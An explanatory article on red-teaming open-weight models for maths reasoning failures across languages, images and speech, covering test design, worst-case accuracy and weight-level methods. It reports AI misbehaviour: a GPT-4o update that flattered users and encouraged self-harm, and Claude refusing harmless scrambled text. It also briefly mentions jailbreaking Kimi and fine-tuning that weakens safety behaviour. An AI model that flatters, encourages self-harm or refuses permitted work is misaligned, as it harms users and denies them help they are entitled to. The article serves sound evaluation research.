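# Red-teaming open-weight frontier models for reasoning failures across languages and input modalities

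## What is red-teaming for reasoning failures, and which models does it concern?

Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately searching for inputs that make it fail. The term comes from military exercises in which one group plays the enemy. Red-teamers of language models usually look for harmful compliance, where the model helps with something its developer trained it to refuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, spent a week on Kimi 2.6, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and got it to produce dangerous information that its safety training should have blocked.

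Red-teaming for reasoning failures looks for harmless requests, typically mathematics problems, that the model gets wrong. A reasoning failure is a wrong answer or an invalid solution to a problem that is well posed and within the model's apparent ability. Ability matters because a wrong answer to an unsolved research problem teaches a tester very little. When a model solves a problem in English but fails the same problem in Swahili, the English solution is evidence that the problem was within its ability.

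Marking differs too. In a safety test somebody has to judge whether a response is harmful, and a correct answer can be the worst outcome. The answer to a maths problem either matches the key or it doesn't. (The two kinds of testing do meet, because a model that misunderstands a dangerous request in another language can look safe for the wrong reason.)

### Searching for failures and measuring an average

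A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and its headline result is an average. A red-teamer wants to know the worst-case accuracy, which is the share of original problems (seed problems) that a model solves in every tested version. Suppose a tester takes 100 problems and writes each in five versions, and the model solves 90 of the 100 in each version. Its average accuracy is 90%. Its worst-case accuracy is also 90% if it misses the same ten problems each time, but only 50% if it misses a different ten each time, because it then fails 50 problems in one version each.

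Composite scores hide even more. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. It excludes Global-MMLU-Lite, a multilingual question set, and MMMU Pro, a set of questions with images, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A model's accuracy in Swahili could therefore fall sharply between two releases without changing its index score.

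Red-teaming can establish that failures exist, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. Testers look where they expect failures and keep the ones they find, so 30 failures in 200 attempts do not imply a 15% error rate for ordinary users. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers usually begin with simple tests that expose a glaring failure, then run larger systematic evaluations to find out how general it is.

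### Open weights, traces, languages and modalities

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model because its developer publishes the weights, whereas a closed model runs on computers that its developer controls. For example, developers in Singapore built Sea-Lion V4, a model for South-East Asian languages, on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen (王, 2026, *国产大模型引领全球开源生态*).

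Developers who release a model's weights don't necessarily disclose its training data. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Even with the full weights, a tester therefore usually can't check whether a model saw a test problem during training.

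These models are still worth studying for practical reasons. Testers who hold the weights can examine and alter the model's internals, which an ordinary API does not allow. Researchers also rely on them heavily. At the latest editions of the three main machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a news report on a survey by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers have derived more than 170,000 models from Qwen, according to the same report. A flaw in a base model may carry over into some of its derivatives, though further training can also remove it or add new flaws.

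The remaining terms are easiest to explain with an example. A full tank holds 240 litres and drains at 6 litres a minute. After how many minutes is it a quarter full? The answer is 30.

Many current models write out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. For the tank problem, the trace might be "A quarter of 240 is 60, so 180 litres must drain, and 180 divided by 6 is 30." If the final answer is wrong, the trace can help locate the mistake. For example, the model may have read "a quarter full" as "a quarter drained". But even if the trace is plausible, the model may not have reached its answer by those steps.

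The input modality is the form in which the model receives the problem, whether typed text, an image or speech. Each form can lead to different errors. In a photograph the 6 may look like an 8, and in a recording "fifteen" may sound like "fifty".

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. Typically, a component called a vision encoder converts the image into numerical vectors, which the language model processes along with the words. To solve the tank problem from a photograph of a worksheet, the model has to read the numbers correctly as well as do the arithmetic.

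A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, such as Swahili or Kazakh. It may still have many speakers, as Swahili does, with tens of millions. Developers often advertise how many languages a model covers (119 for the Qwen models behind Sea-Lion, according to 王), but this number does not measure how well the model reasons in any of them.

Parallel problems are versions of one problem that differ only in language or modality and share the same correct answer. A tester could create them by typing the tank problem in English and in Kazakh, photographing it and reading it aloud. Testers can use parallel problems to measure two gaps. The language gap is accuracy in English minus accuracy in another language, on the same problems in the same modality. The modality gap is accuracy on typed problems minus accuracy on the same problems shown as images or spoken, in the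 same language. A model that solves 92% of typed English problems, 80% of the same problems typed in Swahili and 85% of photographs of the English ones has a language gap of 12 points and a modality gap of 7 points.

### Why the problems are mostly mathematical

Mathematics problems suit this testing mainly because their answers stay the same across languages and formats. The tank is a quarter full after 30 minutes whether the problem is translated, drawn as a diagram, or read aloud in a recording, so the same answer key applies. A program can mark the answers, which makes thousands of trials practical and removes the need for a fluent judge in each language, although the tester still needs someone fluent to check the translations.

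Word problems are also easy to vary. As Song and colleagues describe, researchers turn a problem into a template and draw new numbers, rename the characters or add irrelevant details. They can also swap the unknown with one of the given values. For example, a problem that asks how long a tank takes to drain to a quarter full can instead state that it took 30 minutes and ask how fast the tank drains. New numbers give some protection against memorisation, because the answer a model saw in training is now wrong.

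This choice excludes open-ended argument, since a legal opinion or a historical explanation has no single answer to match. It also excludes tasks whose right answer depends on culture. Song and colleagues cite work in which models' moral judgements shifted with the language of the question. Unlike in the tank example, it is unclear there what a tester should count as the error. One of the two answers may be a mistake, or the model may have picked up different norms from the two languages.

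Grading only the final answer also misses reasoning failures in mathematics, because a model can reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning and still get full marks. Asking for proofs avoids this, but a person or program then has to check them.

### Kinds of failure

Song and colleagues define a reasoning failure more broadly than we do above, as any response that diverges significantly from what one would expect in logical coherence, relevance or factual correctness. They include cases such as word problems with no solution, which a definition restricted to well-posed problems leaves out. Their classification into three types still applies under the narrower definition.

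Fundamental failures come from a model's architecture or training method and appear across many tasks. Counting is the survey's clearest mathematical example. Much of the work the survey covers traces counting errors to how models split text into tokens, how they encode position and what their training data contains. Long multiplication is another example. Accuracy drops quickly as the numbers grow, and the middle digits are especially unreliable. One study found that models were worse at the last digit of a product than at the first, although the last digit is far easier to work out by hand.

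Application-specific limitations appear in a particular domain where people expect models to be competent. Word problems are one example, because solving them requires both arithmetic and understanding the situation the text describes.

A model has a robustness issue when it does well on the standard version of a problem but badly on a version that differs in a way that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the premises or a character's name.

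A failure that appears only when a problem is posed in Swahili, or only when it is shown in a photograph, looks like a robustness issue because the problem itself has not changed. Its cause may still be fundamental, such as too little Swahili text in training. The survey allows for this overlap, describing several failures as fundamental in origin and visible as a lack of robustness. However, it has no section on low-resource languages, and its evidence comes mostly from models that have since been replaced, the latest from around the time of OpenAI's o3-mini in early 2025. It is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for failures than for finding out what current models get wrong.

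An apparent failure can also come from a flaw in the test. In a dispute the survey describes, Shojaee and colleagues reported in 2025 that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed as puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi grew more complex. Lawsen replied that parts of the experimental design may have lowered the scores unfairly. Until such an objection is settled, it is hard to know whether the result belongs in any of the three categories.

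### The leading open-weight models at the end of 2026

The strongest open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index of late October is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46 points. Artificial Analysis tested it before Moonshot released the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, share second place among open-weight models with 32 points. Tencent's Hy4 came out too late for that ranking. Tencent released its weights on 20 November, along with those of a smaller version, Hy4 flash, according to IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*. Chinese developers hold the top places, though Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines also released models this autumn that drew attention on Hugging Face.

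The models accept different types of input. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the inputs for Kimi, and OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* gives the details for DeepSeek and the larger Hy4.

| Model | Developer | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Yes, and video | Not among the listed inputs |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Yes, through a built-in vision encoder | Through a separate recognition tool |
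| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Hy4 | Tencent | Yes, including charts | Tencent offers a separate voice model |
| Hy4 flash | Tencent | Yes | Not among the listed inputs |

The entry for GLM-5.3 is based on its missing scores for image tests such as MMMU-Pro in a benchmark table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The missing scores are consistent with a text-only model but don't prove that it is one. Models that accept images don't necessarily interpret them well. In the same table, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 68.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 47.7 on PerceptionBench, a visual test, compared with 77.6 for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra.

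Among the listed models, support for speech input is weakest. When a separate tool transcribes the speech, as at DeepSeek, the language model receives only the transcript. A wrong answer to a spoken problem may then come from a transcription error, so a tester has to check the transcript before attributing the failure to the model's reasoning.

These models' lag behind closed ones looks short in months but larger in benchmark points. Hugging Face's report puts it at two to five months on some benchmarks, and Tom's Hardware cites estimates of 4.4 months from Mozilla and four months from the research institute Epoch AI. The gap in points has also grown. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index, while on the October version Kimi K3.1 Pro is 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The tests changed between the two versions, and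 60% of the new index rests on private problems or held-out answers. Open-weight developers may have tuned their models more closely to public tests, or the new tests may just be harder. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. In November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65, which makes the gap 19 points if Kimi's score has not changed.

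The gap is also uneven, and wide on some of the tests closest to pure reasoning. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads every model, including closed ones, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. But on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, Kimi scores 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 68%. Tools also change the results. OhmyNews reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 36.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, the test HLE-Diamond is derived from, while Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3. When both could search and run code, DeepSeek scored 63.9 and Claude 63.6. Anyone who tests for reasoning failures therefore has to decide whether to allow tools, which can affect the result more than the choice of model does.

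Finally, a tester who downloads a model still needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and IT之家 puts the file at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. A tester without a cluster can use the model through an API, without direct access to the weights, or run a smaller model. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open model that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor was 23 points below.

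## How is a test for reasoning failures designed and run?

Once a model is running, the tester chooses seed problems to vary. A good seed has a single answer that a program can check. The model should also solve it reliably in its original form, because otherwise a failure on a variant might only mean that the mathematics was too hard. The seeds can be easy. *DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses 501 fairly simple questions for vision-language models and focuses on varying them.

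### Variants, samples and marking

The tester then rewrites each seed in several ways. The tank from the previous section holds 240 litres, drains at 6 litres a minute and is a quarter full after 30 minutes. Its variants could look like this:

| Change | Variant | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | The tank holds 320 litres and drains at 5 litres a minute | 48 minutes |
| Rewording | The question asks when three quarters of the water has run out | 30 minutes |
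| Irrelevant information | The tank stands on a roof 12 metres high | 30 minutes |
| Missing information | The problem leaves out the drain rate | There is no answer |
| New layout | The numbers stand in a table below the question | 30 minutes |

The variant with missing information cannot be solved as written, but testers use such variants because a model that answers "30 minutes" anyway is probably following a familiar pattern and ignoring the text.

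It helps to change one thing at a time. If a variant has new numbers, an extra sentence and a different layout, the tester can't tell which change caused a wrong answer. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) applies this principle to chains of logical deduction in open-weight models to find out which kind of logical pressure causes a failure.

Next, the tester produces every variant in every language and modality, so the number of runs grows quickly. A hundred seeds with five variants each, in three languages and three modalities, make 4,500 versions. Sampling each version five times takes 22,500 runs.

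The repeated samples are necessary because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Zou and colleagues measured repetition consistency, the share of repeated answers that match the first one, and found that it ranged from 92.5% to 99.0% across four models. Some of that agreement comes from their setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. Their count of consistent failures is more useful to a red-teamer. On 21.8% of the seed questions, GPT-4o solved some variants but failed others on every repetition. In one case, the variants moved a graph's sharp corner left or right, and GPT-4o kept placing the corner at zero.

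Marking starts with answer extraction, in which a rule or program finds the final answer in the model's output. Testers usually ask the model to put its answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a program compares it with the answer key. They should record refusals, unreadable answers and outputs that hit the length limit separately from wrong answers, because each scores zero for a different reason.

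Grading answers that aren't numbers often requires a second model, which can also make mistakes. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to grade answers to trick problems, where the correct answer might be "they will never meet". GPT-4o rejected the answer key until they explicitly told it not to.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

Suppose there are *N* seeds with *M* variants each. Let *c*<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if the model answers variant *j* of seed *i* correctly, and 0 if it doesn't. In this notation, the two scores that Zou and colleagues use are

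$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}}{NM} \qquad\qquad \text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} c_{i1}\,c_{i2}\cdots c_{iM}$$

The product in the second formula is 1 only if the model gets every variant of the seed right, so the model gets no credit for a seed if it misses even one variant.

Worst-case accuracy can look alarming even when nothing is systematically wrong. Take a model that is right 90% of the time on each of ten variants, with independent errors. The probability that it solves all ten is

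$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

so its worst-case accuracy is about 35%, although no particular variant gives it trouble. With five variants the figure would be 59%, and with twenty it would be 12%. Two worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if they rest on the same number of variants.

Errors tend to cluster on certain seeds. GPT-4o averaged 63.7% on DynaMath. If its errors were independent and every seed were equally hard, its worst-case accuracy would be about 1%, but it was 34.7%. The clustering persists in newer models. *Sci-Rho* (Azmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2026), which applies the measure in seven languages, reports an average accuracy of 90.3% and a worst-case accuracy of 72.4% for GPT-5.4 on English mathematics. A tester still has to sample the same variant repeatedly to learn whether the misses are random slips or failures that recur on particular variants, because the gap between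 the two scores doesn't distinguish them.

### One problem in 45 runs

Suppose a tester gives a model the tank problem in English, Swahili and Kazakh. In each language, the tester presents it as typed text, as a photograph of a worksheet and as a recording, and takes five samples of each version, for a total of 45 runs. The table shows how many of the five answers to each version were correct (the results are invented).

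| Language | Typed | Photograph | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Swahili | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Kazakh | 5 | 0 | 4 |

The model got 36 of 45 runs right, an average of 80%. To compute worst-case accuracy, the tester first has to decide when a version counts as solved. Requiring all five samples to be right would be too strict, because a model that errs at random in 10% of runs would get all 45 right less than 1% of the time. Under a majority rule, the model solves eight of the nine versions but fails the Kazakh photograph, so the whole seed counts as a failure.

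Outside the Kazakh photograph cell, the model answered wrongly in 4 of 40 runs, never more than once per cell, which looks like random error at a rate of 10%. At that rate, five wrong answers in a row would occur once in 100,000 tries, so the model almost certainly has a specific problem with the Kazakh photograph. A tester who had tried only typed Kazakh and English photographs would not have found it.

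The wrong answers can also suggest what caused the failure. Suppose the wrong answer to the English recording was 26.75 minutes. That would be correct for a 214-litre tank, so the model probably heard "forty" as "fourteen". Suppose the answer to the Kazakh photograph was 10 minutes all five times. That is the time needed to drain a quarter of the tank, so the model seems to have misread the question in the same way each time.

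### Reducing the failure and running it again

A photograph of a worksheet may include a heading, other exercises and a drawing alongside the problem, and any of these extras might cause the model to fail. The tester removes them one by one to find the simplest version on which the model still fails.

Software testers have automated this with a method known as delta debugging. Developers first used it to cut down long bug reports for the Mozilla browser, according to *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020). Zeller and Hildebrandt's standard algorithm splits the input into parts and tests each part alone, then tests what remains when it takes each part away. Whenever a smaller input still fails, the algorithm continues from there, and when none does, it splits more finely. It stops at an input that is "1-minimal", which means that removing any single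 remaining element makes the failure disappear. (A still smaller failing input may exist, because removing two elements together might work where removing either one doesn't.)

The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works through an API. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses it to shorten the worked examples in prompts, and *DDOR* (2026) uses it to isolate the words that make a model refuse a harmless request.

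Cutting a sentence from a mathematics problem can remove a fact that the solution needs, so the tester has to check after each cut that the answer is unchanged. A single run can also go wrong by chance, so the tester has to sample several responses after each cut before deciding whether the failure persists.

Finally, the tester reruns the reduced version with fresh samples and, ideally, new numbers, because the runs that revealed the failure can't show how often it occurs.

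### Locating the failure by adding help

A repeatable failure on the Kazakh photograph could arise when the model reads the image, interprets the Kazakh or does the arithmetic. The tester can narrow down the cause by adding help one step at a time and taking several samples at each step.

The tester first asks the model to transcribe the photograph before solving the problem. If the transcription drops the word for "full" or turns a 6 into an 8, the tester has found a reading error. If the transcription is accurate and the answer is still 10 minutes, the error probably occurs after the reading step. Transcribing the text can also lead the model to the correct answer, in which case it was able to read the page but didn't do so reliably when it went straight to the solution.

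Next, the tester adds a correct transcription to the prompt and leaves the photograph in. If the model now answers 30, the earlier failure came from misreading the text in the image. If it still fails, the image must be interfering even when the model doesn't need it, because the table shows that the model solved the same Kazakh text five times out of five without a photograph.

On another problem, the model might fail in typed Kazakh too, so the tester supplies an English translation. If that fixes the answer, the failure depends on the language, but the tester still can't tell whether the model misunderstood the Kazakh or understood it and reasoned worse in it. If the model also fails in typed English, it has a problem with the mathematics, and the seed should not have passed the first check.

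Each step adds information, but it also lengthens the prompt, and a translator may resolve an ambiguity in the Kazakh version without saying so. The tester should therefore have a fluent speaker compare the two texts before attributing a failure to the model. The same sequence works for recordings, with a transcript of the speech replacing the text from the image.

### Two tests on English text

*Red Teaming for Large Language Models At Scale* (Buszydlik, Dobiczek and colleagues, 2024), from Delft University of Technology, is an early example of program-generated testing. The program produced additions and multiplications, with numbers either up to 100 or between 1,000 and 10,000, and puzzles with three unknowns. It put each question in a plain prompt or in one of four framings, in which the model had to write code and imagine running it, explain the problem first, answer as a famous mathematician,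 or present the solution in a form such as a manual, poem or play. Each setting had 200 questions.

The last framing, a story, lowered accuracy the most. GPT-3.5 solved every easy calculation in the plain version but only 65% in the story version. On the hard ones, its accuracy fell from 46% to 19%, and GPT-4's fell from 55% to 43%. Buszydlik and colleagues found that the model often developed its story at length instead of giving the answer, so not all of these errors are failures of arithmetic.

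The code framing raised GPT-3.5's score on hard calculations by 3.5 points, which is seven questions out of 200 and could be chance. But it cut GPT-4's accuracy on the puzzles from 59% to 13%. A tester who had tried it only on multiplication would have concluded that it was harmless.

These scores are outdated, since both models are from 2023 or earlier and had no calculator. The design is still used because a program that writes the questions can also compute the answers, and it can keep generating new questions.

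*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, April 2026) took the opposite approach and kept the numbers and logic fixed. It applied 13 transformations to the text of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two years of an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Some transformations replace words with defined substitutes or insert double negations. Others interleave two problems, reverse the order of words or letters, or write the text into a grid. The prompt includes the rule and instructions to restore the original text before solving the problem. A script can reverse every transformation exactly, so no mathematical information is lost.

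The closed models did well, except for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while Claude lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process scrambled text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters flag such text as an attack. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nemotron-7B lost 53%. All the models did fairly well on the word substitutions, and the open-weight ones did worst when a transformation broke words into single letters.

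This result does not support a general conclusion about open-weight models, because the five tested have between 7 and 120 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models, and include none of the current leaders.

### Does a scrambled layout test reasoning or reading?

The grids include a horizontal version, in which the text runs left to right along the first row, right to left along the second, and so on, and a vertical version, in which it runs down the first column and up the second. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with the horizontal grid and 65% with the vertical one, while Qwen3-30B scored 16% and about 1%, respectively.

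This is arguably a reasoning failure, because the prompt states the rule and applying a stated rule step by step is close to what people mean by reasoning. Golikov and colleagues describe the decoding as trivial for a person with pen and paper. The mathematics is also identical in both grids, so harder problems can't explain the 34 points that Gemini lost.

But every other row of the horizontal grid is ordinary English, whereas the vertical grid leaves no word intact. Language models receive text as tokens, which are often whole words or large parts of words, so a grid of scattered letters is unlike almost all of their training text. A model that can't put the letters back together can't attempt the mathematics. A model that solves 90% of clean problems but restores only one grid in five would score about 18%, even though its mathematical ability is intact.

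Output length is a further complication because the benchmark counts any output that reaches the limit of about 32,000 tokens as a failure, and decoding uses some of those tokens. On one layout, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems.

Golikov and colleagues recognised the difficulty and ran a second experiment without scrambling. They put several ordinary problems into one prompt and graded only the last one. All five open-weight models did worse on it than when they solved a problem alone, so a long stretch of earlier work can harm later reasoning. Decoding a grid produces such a stretch, so some of the drop in performance on the grids plausibly comes from worse reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

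The vertical scores are best treated as a measure of reading and reasoning combined, and for Qwen3-30B probably mostly of reading. The stepwise diagnosis could separate the two. The models are already told to restore the text first, so a tester could mark the restored text separately and count a wrong answer as a reasoning failure only if the restoration was correct. It is also unclear how far the results carry over to ordinary use. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) points out that the benchmark uses ciphers and reversals at a single level of intensity, whereas a test could use natural variation that gradually becomes stronger.

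### Hand-written, template-based and model-driven search

People are good at finding the one word that changes a problem's meaning. For *Recitation over Reasoning*, 17 annotators collected simple Chinese puzzles and changed one condition in each, so that the new problem looked almost the same but needed a different solution. They produced 215 pairs, 158 in text and 57 with images. In one example, a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water drifts downstream for 8 hours in a 3 km/h current, and the question is how long it takes to return. The boat drifts 24 km, so the return trip at 12 km/h takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1 assumed that the engine was running on the way downstream and answered 12 hours.

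DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, scored 86.5% on the original text problems and 22.7% on the changed ones. It scored 3% on the changed problems that had no solution. That leaves about 28% on the other 126, so the unsolvable problems explain only a small part of the drop.

The models may have taken the odd wording for a typing error and answered what the user probably meant. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding a statement that the problems were correct and should be followed literally. R1's score rose only to 26.3%, while o1's rose from 29.9% to 41.0%. Correcting supposed typos therefore explains some of o1's errors but few of R1's. The instruction also made Gemini 2.0 Pro interpret the original problems so pedantically that its score on them fell from 82% to 44%.

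The study also shows that translation can make a hand-written trap ambiguous. One problem has two cars driving away from each other and asks when they will meet. GPT-4.5's output identified an ambiguity in the English version, where "in opposite directions" can also describe cars that approach each other. Yan and colleagues then spelled out the directions, and o1 still failed, so the failure was real. Without that check, a tester might have blamed the model for the ambiguous wording.

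Writing tests by hand limits how much they cover. The 215 pairs took 17 writers and six reviewers, and they cover only the traps those people thought of. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about manual red-teaming in general, and adds that it is hard for others to reproduce.

Templates such as the Delft program solve the problem of scale, and *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) automates changing the numbers. Templates expose memorised answers well. In DynaMath, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept giving the period of a wave as 2π after the plot had changed. But templates don't test what their author left fixed, such as the difference between a boat that sails and one that drifts.

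Random values can also make a problem harder by accident. Calculation errors made up 18.9% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures in DynaMath, and Zou and colleagues think awkward numbers were the likely cause. A tester can limit this by restricting the values to keep the arithmetic about as easy as in the seed problem.

In a model-driven search, another model writes the variants and adapts them to the target model. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a system in which one model rewrites the problem, a second checks the rewrite, and the target answers. The system searches for a rewrite that keeps the core meaning but leads the target to a wrong answer, within a fixed limit on attempts. For example, five parallel streams of up to ten rewrites each allow at most 50 attempts per problem.

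Such a search can find weak spots that no person would think to test. *MSCR* (2025) lowered the accuracy of nearly all twelve models it tested by replacing a single word in each question. The models' answers also grew longer.

The least reliable step is checking that each variant keeps the original problem's meaning. Replacing "drains" with "fills" changes only one word, but it changes the problem, so a "failure" on the new version is not evidence of poor reasoning. A model that does the checking may make the same mistakes as the target. This risk is greatest in low-resource languages, where the checking model is also likely to be weak, so a fluent speaker has to read the failures before anyone counts them. A search that adapts to one model also gives a poor comparison with others, because it selects variants that exploit that model's weaknesses.

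## What can testers do when they hold the weights?

Most of the tests described so far need only a model's outputs, so a tester can run them through an API. Fine-tuning a model and examining its internals usually require the weights, according to *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a report from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Some closed APIs offer both, but in a very limited form. Holding the weights also gives a tester more control over ordinary prompting.

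### A fixed version, full traces and control of sampling

A downloaded model stays the same until the tester changes it, while the developer of a closed model can replace it at any time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025 and then returned to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A tester who had found a maths failure in the withdrawn version could no longer have rerun the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, lists "version-locked checkpoints" among the advantages of testing open-weight models. A fixed version doesn't explain why a model failed, but if the failure disappears the next day, the tester can rule out a silent update and check whether chance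 or a change in the setup was responsible.

The reasoning trace gets closer to an explanation, but closed models often return only a summary of it. In August 2025 OpenAI released two text-only open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they write the trace to one channel and the answer to another. Anyone who runs the models can read both in full.

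Suppose a model answers 10 minutes to the tank problem in typed Kazakh, and its trace contains the sentence "a quarter of the water must drain". A local tester can edit the trace to check whether this apparent misreading led to the answer. The tester cuts the trace just before that sentence, inserts "three quarters of the water must drain" and lets the model continue. If the answer changes to 30, the misreading is enough to explain the error. If the model still answers 10, something else caused the error.

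The tester also controls how the model picks its words and can read the probability of each candidate word directly. At the point where the model wrote "a quarter", it may have given "three quarters" a probability of 45%. Five samples would give only a rough idea of how close the two probabilities were.

The level of reasoning effort can also change a comparison between languages. The gpt-oss models have three levels. On AIME 2025 without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at low effort and 92.5% at high effort. OpenAI also tested it on a multiple-choice exam that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Going from low to high effort raised the Spanish score from 80.6% to 85.9% and the Yoruba score from 49.7% to 62.4%, which cut the difference between them by about a quarter, from about 31 points to 23.5. A reported difference between languages is therefore incomplete without the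 effort level, although this exam tests knowledge as much as reasoning and the same effect may not hold for mathematics.

### Looking at attention and activations

A tester who runs a model locally can record its activations and attention patterns as it processes a problem. Activations are the numbers each layer computes for every token. Attention patterns show how much each token draws on the tokens before it in each layer.

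For the Kazakh tank problem, the tester might find that the model gave little attention to the word for "full" while it wrote the wrong answer. That is a clue, but attention doesn't measure influence. A token can receive a lot of attention and contribute little to the answer, or an earlier layer may already have copied its meaning to another token. Azmi and colleagues' attention measurements in *Sci-Rho*, which concern problems that combine another language with an image, need the same caution.

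A second method, probing, tests what information the activations contain. The tester collects activations from many Kazakh problems, some about a tank that is a quarter full and some about one that is a quarter drained, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does well on new problems, the activations contain the distinction, which suggests that the error comes later, though the model may never use this information.

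To find out which activations affect the model's answer, the tester has to change them. In activation patching, the tester runs the model on the English version, which it solves, and saves the activations at one layer. The tester then runs the Kazakh version, replacing the activations at that layer with the saved ones. If the model now answers 30, the difference between the two runs at that layer must affect the answer. Repeating this at each layer shows roughly where the Kazakh run goes wrong.

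Patching can also mislead, because the English activations in the later layers may already contain the answer, and a successful patch could have just copied "30" across. A tester can check this by patching in activations from an English problem with other numbers, such as the tank of 320 litres that takes 48 minutes. If the Kazakh run then answers 48, the patch copied the English answer, but if it answers 30, the patch carried over the correct reading of the question and left the Kazakh numbers alone. The two versions also have different numbers of tokens in a different order, so the tester has to decide which positions correspond. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, and researchers have tried it on the multilingual benchmark M3Kang. Its results can mislead too, because a change can raise accuracy without reversing whatever caused the errors.

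### Trying to train the failure away

The tester can also fine-tune the model on Kazakh problems with correct solutions and test it on seeds not in the training set. If a few hundred examples remove the failure, the model probably already had most of the necessary ability, because so little training is unlikely to teach it a language or a branch of mathematics.

The model may have improved for reasons unrelated to Kazakh, though, such as learning the expected answer format or the habits of whoever wrote the problems. So the tester needs a comparison, such as a second copy fine-tuned on the same number of English problems. If both copies improve equally in Kazakh, the improvement didn't come from the Kazakh text in the training set.

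If the failure persists after training, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have used too few examples or poor settings. The same difficulty arises in safety testing, where developers fine-tune a model to see how dangerous it could become. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b still did not reach the "High" capability level in its own framework. Wallace described the aim as a rough upper bound on the harm an attacker could do. The reliability of that bound depends on how well the model was trained, so outside review of the method matters. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI did the fine-tuning but did not attempt an overall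 assessment of the model's capabilities.

Fine-tuning a model to fix one failure can also damage its other behaviour. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the GLM developer Z.ai, cites evidence that even common, harmless training data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. A tester who repairs the Kazakh failure should therefore rerun the other tests, including those in languages the training set left out.

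### Lower numerical precision

Two people who download the same model may run different versions of it. Developers often train and publish weights at 16 bits each, and users with less memory round them to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantization. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the rounding is coarse, although the usual methods rescale the weights in small groups to reduce the error.

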